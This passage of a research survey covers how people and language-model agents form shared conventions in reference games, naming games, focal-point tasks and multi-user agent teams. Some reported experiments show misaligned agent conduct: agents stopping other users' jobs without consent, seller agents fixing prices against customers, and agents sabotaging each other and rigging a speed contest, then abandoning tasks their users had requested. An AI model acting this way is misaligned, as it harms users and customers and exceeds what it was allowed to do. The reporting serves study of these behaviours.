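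These names are conventions, but an outsider can understand them more easily than a private Hanabi code because the outsider can look at the figures too. Bingham (2026), in *TRACE*, notes that matchers in the Hawkins games who chose without replying were right 77% of the time when a figure first came up, compared with one time in twelve for guessing. Given the directors' first messages, six models that match text with images were right 15% to 39% of the time. These models are much simpler than chatbots, but their results show how much understanding a short description depends on seeing the figure as its author did.

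### GPT-5 with people and with itself

*LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (Jones, Lombardi and colleagues, February 2026) compared three kinds of pair: two people, two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5, and a person with GPT-5. Each pair played 50 rounds with the same ten tangrams, in five blocks that each used every figure once. The partners swapped roles after each round. Matchers chose without discussion, and then both partners saw the target and the choice. GPT-5 received the same instructions as the people, plus directions for formatting its answers. The researchers did not tell people whether their partner was human. They recruited 168 students and kept the data from the 109 who finished.

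They also measured how much of a pair's wording carried over from one block to the next. They divided the number of distinct words that two descriptions shared by the number of distinct words in the two combined. "Leaping dancer" after "dancer leaping left" would score 2/3, or 0.67.

| Pair | Accuracy, first to last block | Words per description | Shared wording in the last block |
|---|---|---|---|
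| Two people | 81% to 93% | 20 to 6 | 0.43 |
| Two copies of GPT-5 | 56% to 99% | 58 to 56 | about twice the human figure |
| A person and GPT-5 | 54% to about 70% | about 30 at the end | 0.30 |

The pattern resembles the gap between self-play and cross-play in Hanabi. But the copies of GPT-5 did hardly better than the mixed pairs in the first block, before reaching 86% in the second. Their similarities seem to have helped them learn from their mistakes.

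The mixed pairs may have fallen behind because people and GPT-5 described the figures differently. People mostly used analogies, such as "the ice skater", while GPT-5 listed shapes and their positions. Between two people, 68% of descriptions were analogies and 12% were geometric. Between two copies of GPT-5, 5% were analogies, 38% were geometric and the rest mostly mixed the two. Geometric descriptions are hard for people to work with because every tangram has the same pieces in a different arrangement. The mixed pairs often failed to agree on a style. The person would propose a short name, and GPT-5 would not adopt it.

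Directors generally reused more of the previous wording when it had led to a correct choice. The exception was GPT-5 describing figures to a person, where success made no detectable difference (p = 0.307), so a person who had understood a description could not count on hearing it again. This analysis was exploratory, and a non-significant result does not prove that success had no effect. People may have added to the problem, since they wrote longer messages to GPT-5 than to other people.

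### A prompt for humanlike descriptions

A second experiment by Jones and colleagues tested whether the trouble lay in GPT-5's style, in which case better instructions should have fixed it. They wrote a prompt that told the model to use analogies, keep its descriptions very short and shorten them further as the game went on. They refined the prompt in games between copies of GPT-5 until the descriptions looked human. The 142 participants played in 32 human pairs, 39 pairs with GPT-5 using the original prompt and 39 with GPT-5 using the new one.

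The new prompt removed most of the visible differences. The mixed pairs' descriptions were about as short as those of human pairs, and 53% were analogies. GPT-5 now reused more wording after a success than after a failure. Its partners took it for a human 59% of the time, compared with 12% under the original prompt.

But accuracy rose only slightly and stayed well below that of human pairs. Shared wording was also still lower than in human pairs, and its small increase over the original prompt could have been due to chance. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same prompt did very well, with short, stable and accurate descriptions. The second experiment weakens both explanations from the first, because most of the gap with human pairs remained even though the model now used analogies and kept what had worked.

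Jones and colleagues conclude that partners need to interpret what they see in compatible ways, as well as be able to repeat each other's phrases. "Leaping dancer" is short and sounds human, but it fails if the person sees the dancer in a different figure. A name is a convention only when it leads both partners to the same figure. Similarly, in the Hanabi results, the agent that best predicted human moves was the worst partner for the human proxies.

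Another possible explanation for the experiment's results is that a model told to be brief may shorten a description before its partner has understood the long version. Jones and colleagues did not report separately how well GPT-5 understood people and how well people understood GPT-5, which would help to locate the problem. There is some evidence that models can learn names as listeners. In *Context informs pragmatic interpretation in vision–language models*, Tan, Prystawski and colleagues found that when models had no relevant earlier rounds to draw on, they did much worse than people, but when they had such rounds, they improved dramatically over a game.

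### Shortening a description only while it works

Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025), in *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, rewarded brevity only when the listener still understood. They trained a smaller model, Google's Gemma 3, as a director:

1. A director model and a matcher model play 20 rounds with four images.
2. In each round, the director produces four descriptions of the target, and the matcher makes a guess from each.
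3. The program takes the shortest description that led to a correct guess and compares it with every description that is longer or led to a wrong guess.
4. Training makes the director more likely to produce the winner of each comparison.

If the four descriptions have 12, 9, 7 and 4 words and only the shortest fails, the seven-word description wins all three of its comparisons. The program includes no instruction to reuse earlier words, but reusing them is a good way for the director to be both brief and clear.

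The trained model then described new images to people. Over a game with tangrams, its descriptions became 29% shorter and its listeners' success rose by 27%. With photographs, descriptions became 41% shorter and success rose by 16%. By the last repetition, people also chose faster than with models that lacked this training.

The reward had to include both success and brevity. A model trained for success alone was accurate, but its descriptions grew 7% longer over the game. Training for brevity alone produced short descriptions, but a simulated listener given them performed close to chance.

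Vaduguru and colleagues therefore did get conventions that people could use, but their task was easier than GPT-5's. It had four images instead of ten, and the model only spoke, so it never had to understand or adopt a name that a person had proposed. The tangram version also had a head start in seeing figures as people do, because the researchers had first trained its vision component on descriptions written by people. They did not measure how much this training contributed to the result with human listeners, but it fits the idea that a shared interpretation has to come before a short name.

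### When pairs of models get worse

Two copies of a model don't always improve together. In *LVLMs and Humans Ground Differently in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) used photographs of baskets, which also lack ready-made names. The director described 12 baskets in order, and the matcher had to pick them out of a larger set and put them in the same order. The partners could chat freely and kept their roles for all four rounds. The study covered 89 pairs and used GPT-5.2 with its reasoning turned off.

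| Director | Matcher | Accuracy in the first round | Average change per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Person | 80% | +4.0 points |
| GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.2 | 92% | −5.3 points |
| GPT-5.2 | Person | 85% | −15.3 points |
| Person | GPT-5.2 | lowest of the four | −1.1 points (not significant) |

Accuracy fell most when GPT-5.2 described and a person listened, the same pairing in which GPT-5 had not kept using wording that worked. In later rounds, GPT-5.2 sometimes described the baskets in the wrong order or added new words to a description that had already worked. Some people asked questions and then gave up. When a person described and GPT-5.2 listened, accuracy hardly changed, but these pairs needed far more words and turns than any others.

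Researchers from both teams then examined why copies of a model had improved in one study and declined in the other. In *Implicit vs. Explicit Prompting Strategies for LVLMs in Referential Communication*, Zeng, Paige and colleagues (2026) ran 40 basket games between copies of GPT-5.2 or the newer GPT-5.5. Half the games used a general instruction to be concise but informative, and half used blunt orders to get down to one or two words. Accuracy was high under both prompts. The earlier decline did not return, possibly because the models could still see the pictures from previous rounds, which they could not do in the first basket study. The researchers did not test this change on its own.

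GPT-5.5 pairs used about 710 words per round under the general instruction and 76% fewer under the blunt orders to be brief. By the fifth round under those orders, they described all 12 baskets in about 33 words in total, and accuracy was 97.5%. Zeng and colleagues regard this as obedience to the prompt, since the same model did not shorten its descriptions when it had only the general instruction and its shared history. The two prompts also differed in other ways, such as answer format, so the order to be brief may not account for the whole difference.

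Shared wording between copies can also be misleading, because they may not have developed it together. Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 copies with 42 human pairs in another tangram game. They also built artificial pairs by combining rounds from different games in which the directors described the same target at a similar stage. If partners share wording because of their history together, real pairs should share more than artificial ones. Among people, the odds that a turn contained a shared phrase were nearly seven times as high in real pairs as in artificial ones. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained a shared phrase in both real and artificial pairs.

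GPT-5 averaged about 59 words per turn in that study, compared with 7 for people, so almost every turn was bound to contain something familiar. The measure could therefore hardly detect a real agreement between two copies. Still, the result makes the high overlap in Jones and colleagues' experiment less convincing as evidence of a convention. The rise in accuracy from 56% to 99% is better evidence, because the copies could only have improved that much by learning something during the game.

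All these results concern particular models, and models have changed quickly. In *Comparing Human & Machine Communication Patterns through a Tangram Game*, Zhao and Conwell (2025) tested pairs of five earlier models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, on a version of the game. Human accuracy rose from 78% to 96%, while the models' accuracy stayed between 10% and 30%. GPT-5 pairs later reached 99% in Jones and colleagues' version. Newer models have since replaced GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5. The GPT-5.5 games had no human players, so they can't show whether people and models now understand each other better.

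Pairs of different models may have the same difficulty as a person paired with a model. Zeng and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 did worse in basket games with Gemini 3 Pro or Claude Opus 4.5 than with a copy of itself, though they ran only one or two games per combination. When GPT-5.2 played with Gemini, accuracy fell to 50% by the fourth round, whichever model was the director.

### Groups of people and agents

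Language models can also settle on conventions among themselves, but many real groups will include people. In *AI agents reshape consensus formation in human groups*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied groups of 24 in which some members were agents running Qwen2.5-VL, an older Chinese model. In each of 40 rounds, the members met in random pairs. Both partners described the same tangram, then saw each other's description and a score for how similar the two were. The table shows the average similarity between all members' descriptions at the end, where 1 means identical.

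| Share of agents | Similarity at the end |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| 12.5% | 0.75 |
| 33.3% | 0.53 |
| 50% | 0.59 |
| 75% | 0.73 |

When a group included only a few agents, they adapted to the people and slightly strengthened the group's agreement. When agents made up a third or half of the group, neither side fully adapted to the other. At 75% agents, the group agreed again, but it adopted the agents' kind of wording, with "triangle" and "square" replacing words such as "rabbit" and "sit". People also said they agreed less with the final description. The results seem to come from one group at each proportion of agents, so some of the differences may reflect the particular people involved.

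The agents' influence depended on their consistency. They started with similar descriptions and changed them less than people did. When Chen and colleagues told the agents in the one-third condition to stick more firmly to their own wording, agreement in the group fell by a further 10%. Replacing the model with a weaker version that could not keep its wording steady raised similarity from 0.53 to 0.73, because the people could then agree among themselves.

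## Language-model agents settling on conventions with one another

When language models joined human groups in the tangram experiments, people sometimes ended up using the models' words. A group of only models has no human habits to fit in with, but its members still need a way to agree. They can each pick the option that seems most obvious, adjust to one another over many meetings, or follow a rule stated in advance. Depending on the method, a newcomer needs the same sense of what is obvious, time to learn the group's habits, or a copy of the rule.

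### Agreeing without talking

Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, gave more than 20 models focal-point questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. Each city had its own 14 multiple-choice questions. Participants either picked an answer, guessed what a random partner would pick, or tried to match the partner's answer. The main comparison with people covers seven models from the Llama, Qwen and GPT-oss families, which answered each question 90 times with the options in varying orders.

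The researchers measured agreement with a coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen participants gave the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

Here n is the number of participants and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If seven of ten participants choose the first of four options and one chooses each of the others, the index is (7 × 6)/(10 × 9), or 0.47. Multiplying the index by the number of options makes different questions comparable, because random choice then averages 1 on every question. Full agreement on a question with four options gives 4.

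Models agreed with one another more than people did when participants picked answers without considering a partner. This agreement doesn't require coordination, since models with similar training may simply prefer the same answer. The gap narrowed once participants had a partner to consider. Models still did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions, but people did clearly better on the Nottingham ones.

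Aharon and colleagues attribute this to people and models having different ideas of what stands out. People often chose options with a cultural or personal meaning, while the models favoured options that were central in some way. More reasoning didn't help. GPT-oss-120B often wrote an elaborate justification and then took the first option on the list, even though the lists were in random order, so a partner might see a different option first.

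A short instruction to choose the option most culturally relevant to humans helped much more, and with it the models agreed with one another at least as often as people did. Asking for the option most salient to humans had little effect. However, the index measures agreement only within a group, so ten models that all choose the middle option and ten people who all choose the last one would both get perfect scores, even though no model would match a person. The paper reports that prompting also improved coordination between people and models, but it warns that the cultural prompt aligns models with one particular population.

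Agreement was substantially higher among models from the same family than in a mixed group. This way of agreeing depends more than any other on the models being alike, unless the situation itself suggests an answer. The researchers also used a bargaining game in which two players see disks on a board and each assign every disk to one of the two players. If they agree, the chosen player gets the disk's value, and if they disagree, both lose a fifth of it. An obvious rule is to give each disk to the closer player, which a stranger can work out from the board. When paired with recorded human choices, GPT-oss-120B played much like a program that follows this rule, averaging 28.5 points while the human side averaged 32.0. Telling the model to be greedy lowered both averages slightly, to 27.3 and 31.5.

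A test with 65 records of missing hikers shows how hard it is to know when an obvious answer is the right one. Models used a map to guess where each hiker had been found. Prompting them to look for places that stood out reduced the average error by only 11 metres across all 65 cases. In the 36 cases where GPT-5.5 judged that the hiker had ended up near a distinctive feature, the error fell from 2,580 to 2,410 metres. But GPT-5.5 could see the true location when it made that judgement, and a search team couldn't. The hikers also weren't trying to match anyone's guess, so this was a test of prediction more than of coordination.

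Thinking alike causes trouble when agents need to do different things. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes 30 agents, all running on the same model, that started work on a shared program at the same time. Eighteen of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". The coordination index, which is the chance that two agents drawn at random chose the same name, was therefore at least 35%, even though the possible names were practically unlimited. In another experiment, agents sharing a queue with limited capacity all began repeating their requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the queue accepted 117 jobs.

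### The naming game

Agents that meet repeatedly can also reach agreement by adjusting to one another. Researchers study this with the naming game. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran it with groups of 24 agents, all using the same model:

1. The program picks two agents at random and shows each the same ten letters in a random order.
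2. Each agent chooses a letter without seeing the other's choice.
3. Both gain 100 points if the letters match and lose 50 if they don't.
4. Each agent's prompt keeps a record of its last five rounds, with both choices and the points.
5. The program picks another pair, and the process repeats.

The prompt didn't mention a group, and agents had no incentive to agree with anyone except their current partner. Even so, groups using each of the four models settled on a single letter. Three of the models, which newer ones have since replaced, did so within 15 rounds of play across the group. Groups of 200 and groups that could choose from all 26 letters also reached agreement.

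A version with two letters shows how this happens. In one set of simulations, an agent whose first choice matched its partner's repeated it 99.4% of the time, and an agent whose first choice failed to match switched 97.3% of the time. So if one agent says M and the other says Q, both will probably switch. If they met again straight away, they would fail to match again, but they usually meet other agents next. When one letter happens to be slightly more common in the group, agents who choose it are more likely to match and repeat it, which makes it more common still.

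The letters should be interchangeable, but some won much more often than others, and the favourites differed between models. Part of the reason is individual preference. Given the whole alphabet, agents overwhelmingly started with A, and the group always settled on it. But groups also developed favourites when their members had none at the start. After one particular history of two failed rounds with M and Q, agents chose M next 84.8% of the time. With the letters swapped in that history, they chose Q only 45.1% of the time. Other-play assumes that players treat symmetric options alike, but these agents did so only until they had a history.

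Such small asymmetries can determine the result in larger groups. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026) describes a follow-up by Flint and colleagues, who recorded how often each model chose each word after each history and then used those probabilities to simulate large groups. Above a certain size, every group that reached agreement settled on the same word. That size ranged from two agents to about ten thousand, depending on the model and the pair of words.

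A word that groups of one model always settle on can still be a convention if the other word would also have been stable in a group that started with it, just as keeping left is stable where everyone does it. This is true in some cases, although groups of that model never reach the other word by themselves. A researcher who has simulated the model can predict which word it will settle on, but a fresh copy of the same model may not be able to, because its preference shows up only after a few rounds. An agent based on another model may lean towards a different word.

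Different models can still agree if they can talk. In *KoAGE* (2026), groups of four agents coined Korean words through discussion. A group counted as sharing a name if at least two agents reported the same one afterwards, which is a low standard. Groups that mixed four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, met it in 97% of sessions, compared with 79% to 100% for groups using only one of those models. Smaller models did much worse. Influence in the mixed groups was unequal, with GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3 Flash proposing 25 of the 31 shared names.

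### Overturning a settled name

Once a group has settled on a name, it keeps it indefinitely unless something disturbs it. Ashery and colleagues tested how firmly groups keep a name by adding a committed minority of agents that always said the other one. At the start, every ordinary agent remembered five successful rounds with the old name. If the minority was large enough, all the ordinary agents switched to its name. Otherwise, the group stayed in a mixed state in which the committed agents kept causing mismatches.

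The number of committed agents may matter so much because it affects how many ordinary agents have recently met one. In a group of 24 with one committed agent, an ordinary agent's chance of having met it in the last five rounds is 1 − (22/23)⁵, or 20%. With six committed agents, the chance of having met at least one is 1 − (17/23)⁵, or 78%. Most ordinary agents then soon remember a failure with the old name, and some have begun to switch. The agents that switch cause further failures for the rest.

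Theoretical models put the committed minority needed to overturn a convention at between 10% and 40% of the group, and Ashery and colleagues cite an experiment with people that supports about 25%. The language models had no single threshold. Overturning a name that the group tended to favour took a larger minority than overturning a less favoured one, and the difference varied widely between models. Under this scoring, a committed agent that keeps using the new name loses 50 points each time it meets an agent that still uses the old one.

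### Conformity in groups of a thousand

Agents can end up making the same choice even when they gain nothing from it. *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) describes an experiment by Giordano De Marzo and colleagues, published in *Science Advances*. Each agent in a simulated group began with one of two meaningless options. Agents then took turns seeing what all the others had chosen and choosing again. They had no memory, no reward for agreeing and no instruction to follow the majority.

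Most of the ten models tested still tended to choose the more popular option. De Marzo's team found that a single number for each model, which they call the majority force, described how strong this tendency was. Using the same mathematics that describes how atoms in a magnet line up, they estimated how large a group could become before agreement was extremely unlikely. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 or more for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still reached agreement with 1,000 agents, the largest group in the study. Newer models have replaced all of these, but within the study, the more capable models could generally reach agreement in larger groups.

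These agents had no coordination problem to solve, so their conformity doesn't show that they can establish useful conventions. In the naming game, by contrast, agents see only their own partners' choices and earn points for matching. A newcomer that sees everyone's choices can join the majority at once, but the majority may be wrong.

Anthropic tested what happens when the majority is wrong by having four agents choose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the worse option, but the facts each held alone, taken together, favoured the better one. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time. Groups using Mythos 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models, chose the better option about 85% of the time, but groups using other models did so in only 17% to 36% of cases, which is worse than chance. The agents based their agreement on the facts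 they shared, and the facts each held alone had too little effect on the vote.

### When agreement inside a group hurts outsiders

A newcomer that can learn should find a settled group easy to join. In the naming game with ten letters, its first guess is right one time in ten and scores −35 points on average. After that, it can copy its last partner and be right every time, because everyone uses the same letter. Copying the last partner is much less reliable in a group that hasn't settled.

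But once a group has settled on a letter, a newcomer has to do all the adapting. Before that, either partner may switch after a mismatch, so a new arrival has some influence on the result. Afterwards, its partner remembers a run of successes and has little reason to change after one failure. A fixed program that always says another letter will lose 50 points in nearly every round. A visitor who meets the group only once and guesses wrong will also lose 50 points.

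Two settled groups can also do badly if they merge. Suppose each group has 24 agents and the two groups use different letters. After the merger, an agent meets someone from the other group in 24 of every 47 rounds on average, so its score falls from 100 points per round to about 23 until one group switches letters. More practice within each group before the merger would only have filled more of the agents' memories with a letter that the other group doesn't use.

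Outsiders can lose from a convention even when they understand it perfectly. Anthropic had three to eight agents sell goods in a simulated market, each with the same costs and the aim of maximising its own profit. When the agents had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. When they couldn't communicate, they still matched each other's prices to the penny by watching a public list. The sellers benefited from being able to predict one another, while their customers paid more.

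Words that agents coin spread unevenly too. MoltBook is an online community of AI agents, with more than 170,000 registered. According to *Lexical Persistence Without Semantic Entrenchment in AI Agent Communities* (2026), agents there invented the word "crustafarian" for followers of a religious movement they had started. It was one of the more successful new words, reaching over 80 of the site's communities, yet the agents that adopted it, at least 521, are only about 0.3% of those registered. Many registered agents may be inactive, so the share among active ones could be higher. The agents have no lasting memory of earlier conversations on the site. A word survives because they keep coming across it in posts, and a newcomer can learn it only by reading posts that use it.

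Designers can give a group of agents some starting vocabulary. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams* (2026), teams of ten agents shared their progress on a forum. The agents' instructions introduced three tags, WIN, NEW and FAIL. The agents used these but also made up many of their own, so a newcomer who had read only the instructions would have known some of the team's tags and had to infer the rest.

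### Agents that serve different users

Rules matter more when agents have different people to please. Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, built four environments in which several users each have their own agent but share something limited. They compared teams of separate agents that could exchange messages with a single agent that served everyone. The percentages below are averages for two models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order:

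| Environment | What the users share | Measure | Separate agents | One agent for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research jobs | An overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Merge queue | Time to test and add code before a release | Value of the code added, as a share of the best feasible plan | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Clinic | A full appointment calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 71%, 65% | 84%, 74% |
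| Personal assistant | A group order or booking | One user's specific request honoured | About half the single agent's rate | About twice the teams' rate |

Every team consisted of copies of one model, but this similarity did not prevent failures. With research jobs, larger teams had more agents that never acted. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. GPT and Qwen agents often stopped or shrank other users' jobs without consent, between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run. Runs with such interference usually scored higher, though the users whose jobs were stopped may not have benefited.

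Teams with a leader did better than teams without one at every size, whether the leader controlled the jobs or could only give advice. The leader had no jobs of its own, and its instructions were to get as much value as possible from the budget. When its instructions also told it to rank jobs by value, teams serving four or eight users did better than the single agent. Teams serving sixteen users improved but still did worse than the single agent.

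In the merge queue, teams with clear priorities did well even without a leader. Without guidance, the teams rarely added the most valuable code first. When every agent knew the release manager's order of priority and a leader announced which piece of code to drop, both models reached 97% of the best feasible value. Without the leader, Opus 5 did about as well with the priority list alone, and Sonnet 5 did about as well when its agents also knew to drop the last item.

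The clinic needed a different rule because agents often offered an urgent patient a later appointment or a waiting-list place when they should have moved a routine appointment. Exchanging messages didn't solve this. With Opus 5, teams that could only use shared patient notes and the calendar succeeded in 81% of cases, compared with 70% for teams that could also send messages. Paliskara and colleagues then told every agent to book urgent patients for the same day, to act on information that arrived through someone else, and to finish the booking before ending the call. Success rose to 95% for Opus 5 and 92% for Sonnet 5, in both cases higher than a single agent achieved with the same model.

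Group orders failed for a more mundane reason. The agent that placed the order had nearly always been sent the user's request, but it had the message in view in only 47% to 67% of cases. If the message was in view, the final order honoured the request 56% to 68% of the time, and otherwise only 19% to 36%. Written rules against checking out early or overriding other users' choices helped, but the teams stayed well below the single agent. What worked better was a block in the ordering system that prevented checkout until the agent had read its messages. The researchers reran orders that had previously failed:

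| Change | Opus 5: request honoured | Sonnet 5: request honoured |
|---|---|---|
| None | 46% | 30% |
| Only a leader can check out | 47% | 29% |
| Checkout blocked until messages are read | 73% | 62% |

Having a leader made no detectable difference to the group orders, although leaders had helped the research teams with the computing budget, where someone was needed to rank the jobs. The agents placing group orders needed to receive the information before deciding, and a leader who hasn't read its messages is no better informed than anyone else.

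### Leaders, roles and shared code

Anthropic's experiments suggest that appointing a leader is not enough. It asked teams of 10 to 80 agents to build a fantasy game in 12 hours. Some teams had to organise themselves, some were given a list of roles to fill, and others had a "CEO" agent that assigned the work. The instructions made little difference, and all the games were bad. In the research-jobs experiment, by contrast, leaders had a defined measure to maximise, and the most successful ones also had a way to rank the work.

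Anthropic also measured how the agents worked together. One measure was the share of proposed code changes that made it into the game. The other was code sharing, which is low when agents keep to their own files. If an agent wrote a share w of each file it worked on, its score is

Σ w(1 − w) / Σ w

An agent that wrote all of one file and a quarter of another scores (0 + 0.25 × 0.75)/1.25, or 0.15. An agent that edits only its own files scores 0.

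Agents running the older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but got in each other's way. Teams of 80 proposed 876 and 980 changes respectively, and most never made it into the game. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes in, but mainly because each agent stayed in its own files. Of the five models, only Sonnet 5 combined a fairly high level of sharing with a high rate of accepted changes. Staying in one's own files is a sensible convention for strangers because it takes little knowledge of the others' habits, but it works less well when the parts of a task depend heavily on one another.

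Some work hardly requires conventions. When Anthropic had 45 agents search software for security flaws and compare notes on a forum, the team using Mythos Preview found 266 flaws, while agents working separately found 21. But the team used about four times as much computation and searched more widely. In the areas both searched, they found flaws at a similar rate per unit of computation. One agent missing a flaw didn't affect another's work, so the agents lost little if their habits differed.

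### What a newcomer can use

A stated rule is the easiest kind of convention for a newcomer to adopt, because the newcomer only has to read it and be able to follow it, without similar training or a history with the group. In Hanabi, a written description of the conventions helped Chirra and colleagues' programs play with an unfamiliar bot. The multi-user experiments are less direct evidence, because Paliskara and colleagues gave the rules to whole teams from the start, and all the members used the same model. They did not add a latecomer or an agent from another company to a team that already had its own habits.

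Learning through interaction is the next best option if the newcomer has time and mistakes do little harm. In the naming game, a newcomer can learn a settled group's letter from one mismatch, but learning a whole vocabulary of tags or Hanabi signals takes longer. Relying on what seems obvious takes no time, so it may be the only option in a single encounter. It is the least reliable option between different models, except where both can see a cue, such as the distance to a disk.

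Agents sometimes write the rules themselves, and those rules may favour whoever proposes them. In another Anthropic experiment, three copies of a model were each asked to convert the same program to a different programming language, and none knew about the others. They usually started by sabotaging one another. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, and in several the agents agreed to hold a speed contest between the three versions. The agent working in Rust, a language known for speed, looked for measures that would seem neutral but would probably favour it. The other two accepted the result and abandoned the conversions their users had asked for.

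## People taking advantage of cautious machines on the road and in games

Partners in Hanabi and Overcooked share a score, so neither can gain at the other's expense. On the road, both sides want to avoid a crash, but each would rather go first. Suppose an agent and a partner reach a crossing at the same moment, and each either goes or yields. The agent's payoff comes first:

| | Partner goes | Partner yields |
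|---|---|---|
| **Agent goes** | −5, −5 | 3, 1 |
| **Agent yields** | 1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the partner knows that the agent always yields, the partner always goes and gets 3, while the agent gets 1. If the agent always goes and the partner believes it will, the partner yields and the agent gets the 3.

Both could make themselves unpredictable instead. If the partner goes with probability *p*, the agent earns −5*p* + 3(1 − *p*) = 3 − 8*p* on average by going and *p* by yielding. These are equal when *p* is one third, so the game has an equilibrium in which each side randomly goes one time in three. Each then earns only 1/3 on average, because they crash one time in nine and both wait four times in nine. An agent earns more, 1, by always yielding to a partner that takes advantage of it and always goes.

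Taking turns by a known rule earns each side an average of 2. If a partner goes every time against an agent that keeps strictly to its turns, the partner earns 3 half the time and −5 the other half, an average of −1, so it does better to follow the rule. The agent also loses by holding firm, averaging −2 against a partner who always goes. But if the partner expects the agent to give in, the agent is back to earning 1.

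An agent that always yields is as predictable as one that keeps to its turns, but it earns half as much. Who gains depends on which rule the agent follows and how ready it is to enforce that rule, not on predictability alone.

The agent doesn't have to enforce its turns every time. Suppose that when it sees its partner going out of turn, it goes anyway with probability *e*. The partner earns 3(1 − *e*) − 5*e* = 3 − 8*e* on average by going and 1 by waiting, so waiting is better if *e* is above one quarter. If the partner loses 1,000 points in a crash instead of 5, the agent needs to go anyway only about one time in 500 to make waiting better.

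### Trusting a machine and taking its points

Whether people push ahead may also depend on who they are dealing with. For *Algorithm exploitation*, Karpus, Krüger and colleagues (2021) ran nine online experiments with nearly 2,000 people. Each person played a game once for small sums of money and knew whether their partner was a person or an AI agent. The agents imitated the choices people had made in the same games.

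In the Trust game, the first player can stop at 30 points each or trust the second player, who then chooses between 70 points for each player and 100 for themselves and nothing for the first. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each player earns more by defecting whatever the other does, but both earn more if both cooperate than if both defect. Chicken is the closest to the crossing game. A player who pushes ahead gets 100 if the other holds back, but both get nothing if both push ahead. Unlike at the crossing, both players do well if both hold back, getting 70 each.

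| Game | Cooperated with a person | Cooperated with an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| Trust, second player | 75% | 34% |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 49% | 36% |
| Chicken | 69% | 56% |
| Stag hunt | 86% | 80% (difference not significant) |

People expected AI agents to be about as cooperative as other people. Among second players in the Trust game, 83% expected an agent to trust them and 79% expected this of a person. But they were more willing to take advantage of that cooperation when the partner was a machine. A wish to beat machines doesn't explain this well, because people treated both kinds of partner about equally in the stag hunt, where players earn fewer points if they abandon a cooperative partner.

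In the last experiment, the second player could take a risk purely for the first player's benefit. Of the people who received this favour, 43% returned it when the other player was a person and 22% when it was an AI agent. Those who kept everything felt less guilty if they had played with an agent.

The Trust result held up with another 422 people, half of whom learned that the agent earned money for the institution it represented. The Chicken result, which matters more for traffic, held up less well. Another 214 people cooperated with AI agents more than earlier participants had. Karpus and colleagues attribute this partly to people exploiting the agents somewhat less, and partly to people being more cautious and willing to cooperate in general, possibly because of the pandemic.

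The effect differs between countries. In *Human cooperation with artificial agents varies across countries*, Karpus, Shirai and colleagues (2025) repeated two of the games with 600 people in Japan and compared the results with those of the earlier American participants. In Japan, second players in the Trust game cooperated with 66% of people and 56% of AI agents, a difference that could be due to chance. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the two rates were almost identical. On a scale from 0 to 6, people in Japan who had taken advantage of an agent rated their guilt at 2.5 on average, compared with 0.7 for Americans.

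People may treat a machine better if they know that doing so benefits a person. In an experiment with 1,198 people, von Schenk, Klockmann and Köbis (2023), in *Social Preferences Toward Humans and Machines*, found that people returned favours to machines more when they knew a person would receive the machine's payoff. If the same holds on the road, people would show more consideration to a driverless taxi with a passenger than to an empty one.

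People still take advantage of an AI when it acts for another person. In *Generative AI Triggers Welfare-Reducing Decisions in Humans* (Dvorak, Stumpf and colleagues, 2024), 3,552 people played games in which AI sometimes made the partner's decision. They were less fair, trusting and cooperative towards the AI, and coordinated less well with it. Not all of this is exploitation, since poor coordination can leave both sides worse off.

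### Fair agents and agents that always cooperate

An agent's behavior can overcome people's reluctance to cooperate with machines. In *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, people played ten rounds, each with a new partner, and exchanged messages before choosing. They knew whether each partner was a person or a language model. People cooperated with agents designed to be fair about as much as with other people, but significantly less with selfish or cooperative agents. The cooperative agents were highly predictable, since they cooperated with hardly any variation, but people still cooperated with them less than with other people.

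That fits the crossing game, where an agent that demands its share of turns does better than one that always yields. *Normative Equivalence in human–AI Cooperation* (2026) goes further and concludes that cooperation in mixed groups depends on how the members behave, not on whether they are human. The Trust results are hard to reconcile with such a general claim, because the AI agents there behaved as people did and still got less in return. But those players met only once and couldn't talk, so an agent couldn't show that it expected fair treatment.

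### When other people may be using AI

AI can also reduce cooperation between people. Atella-Suri and Kube (2026), in *Cooperation and coordination when others may use AI*, recruited 241 people and compared two groups of about 80 who were not allowed to use AI. One group knew that nobody was allowed to use it, and the other knew that some of their partners might be.

Participants played two games in teams of four. In the first, each person had 20 tokens, and every token put into a shared fund paid 0.4 to each of the four members. A contribution therefore helped the team but cost the giver money. In the second, each person chose how many of 20 hours to spend on a joint project and earned

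20 − own hours + 1.6 × the fewest hours anyone on the team spent

If everyone gives 20 hours, each earns 32, and if everyone gives none, each earns 20. Someone who gives 20 hours while a teammate gives none earns nothing.

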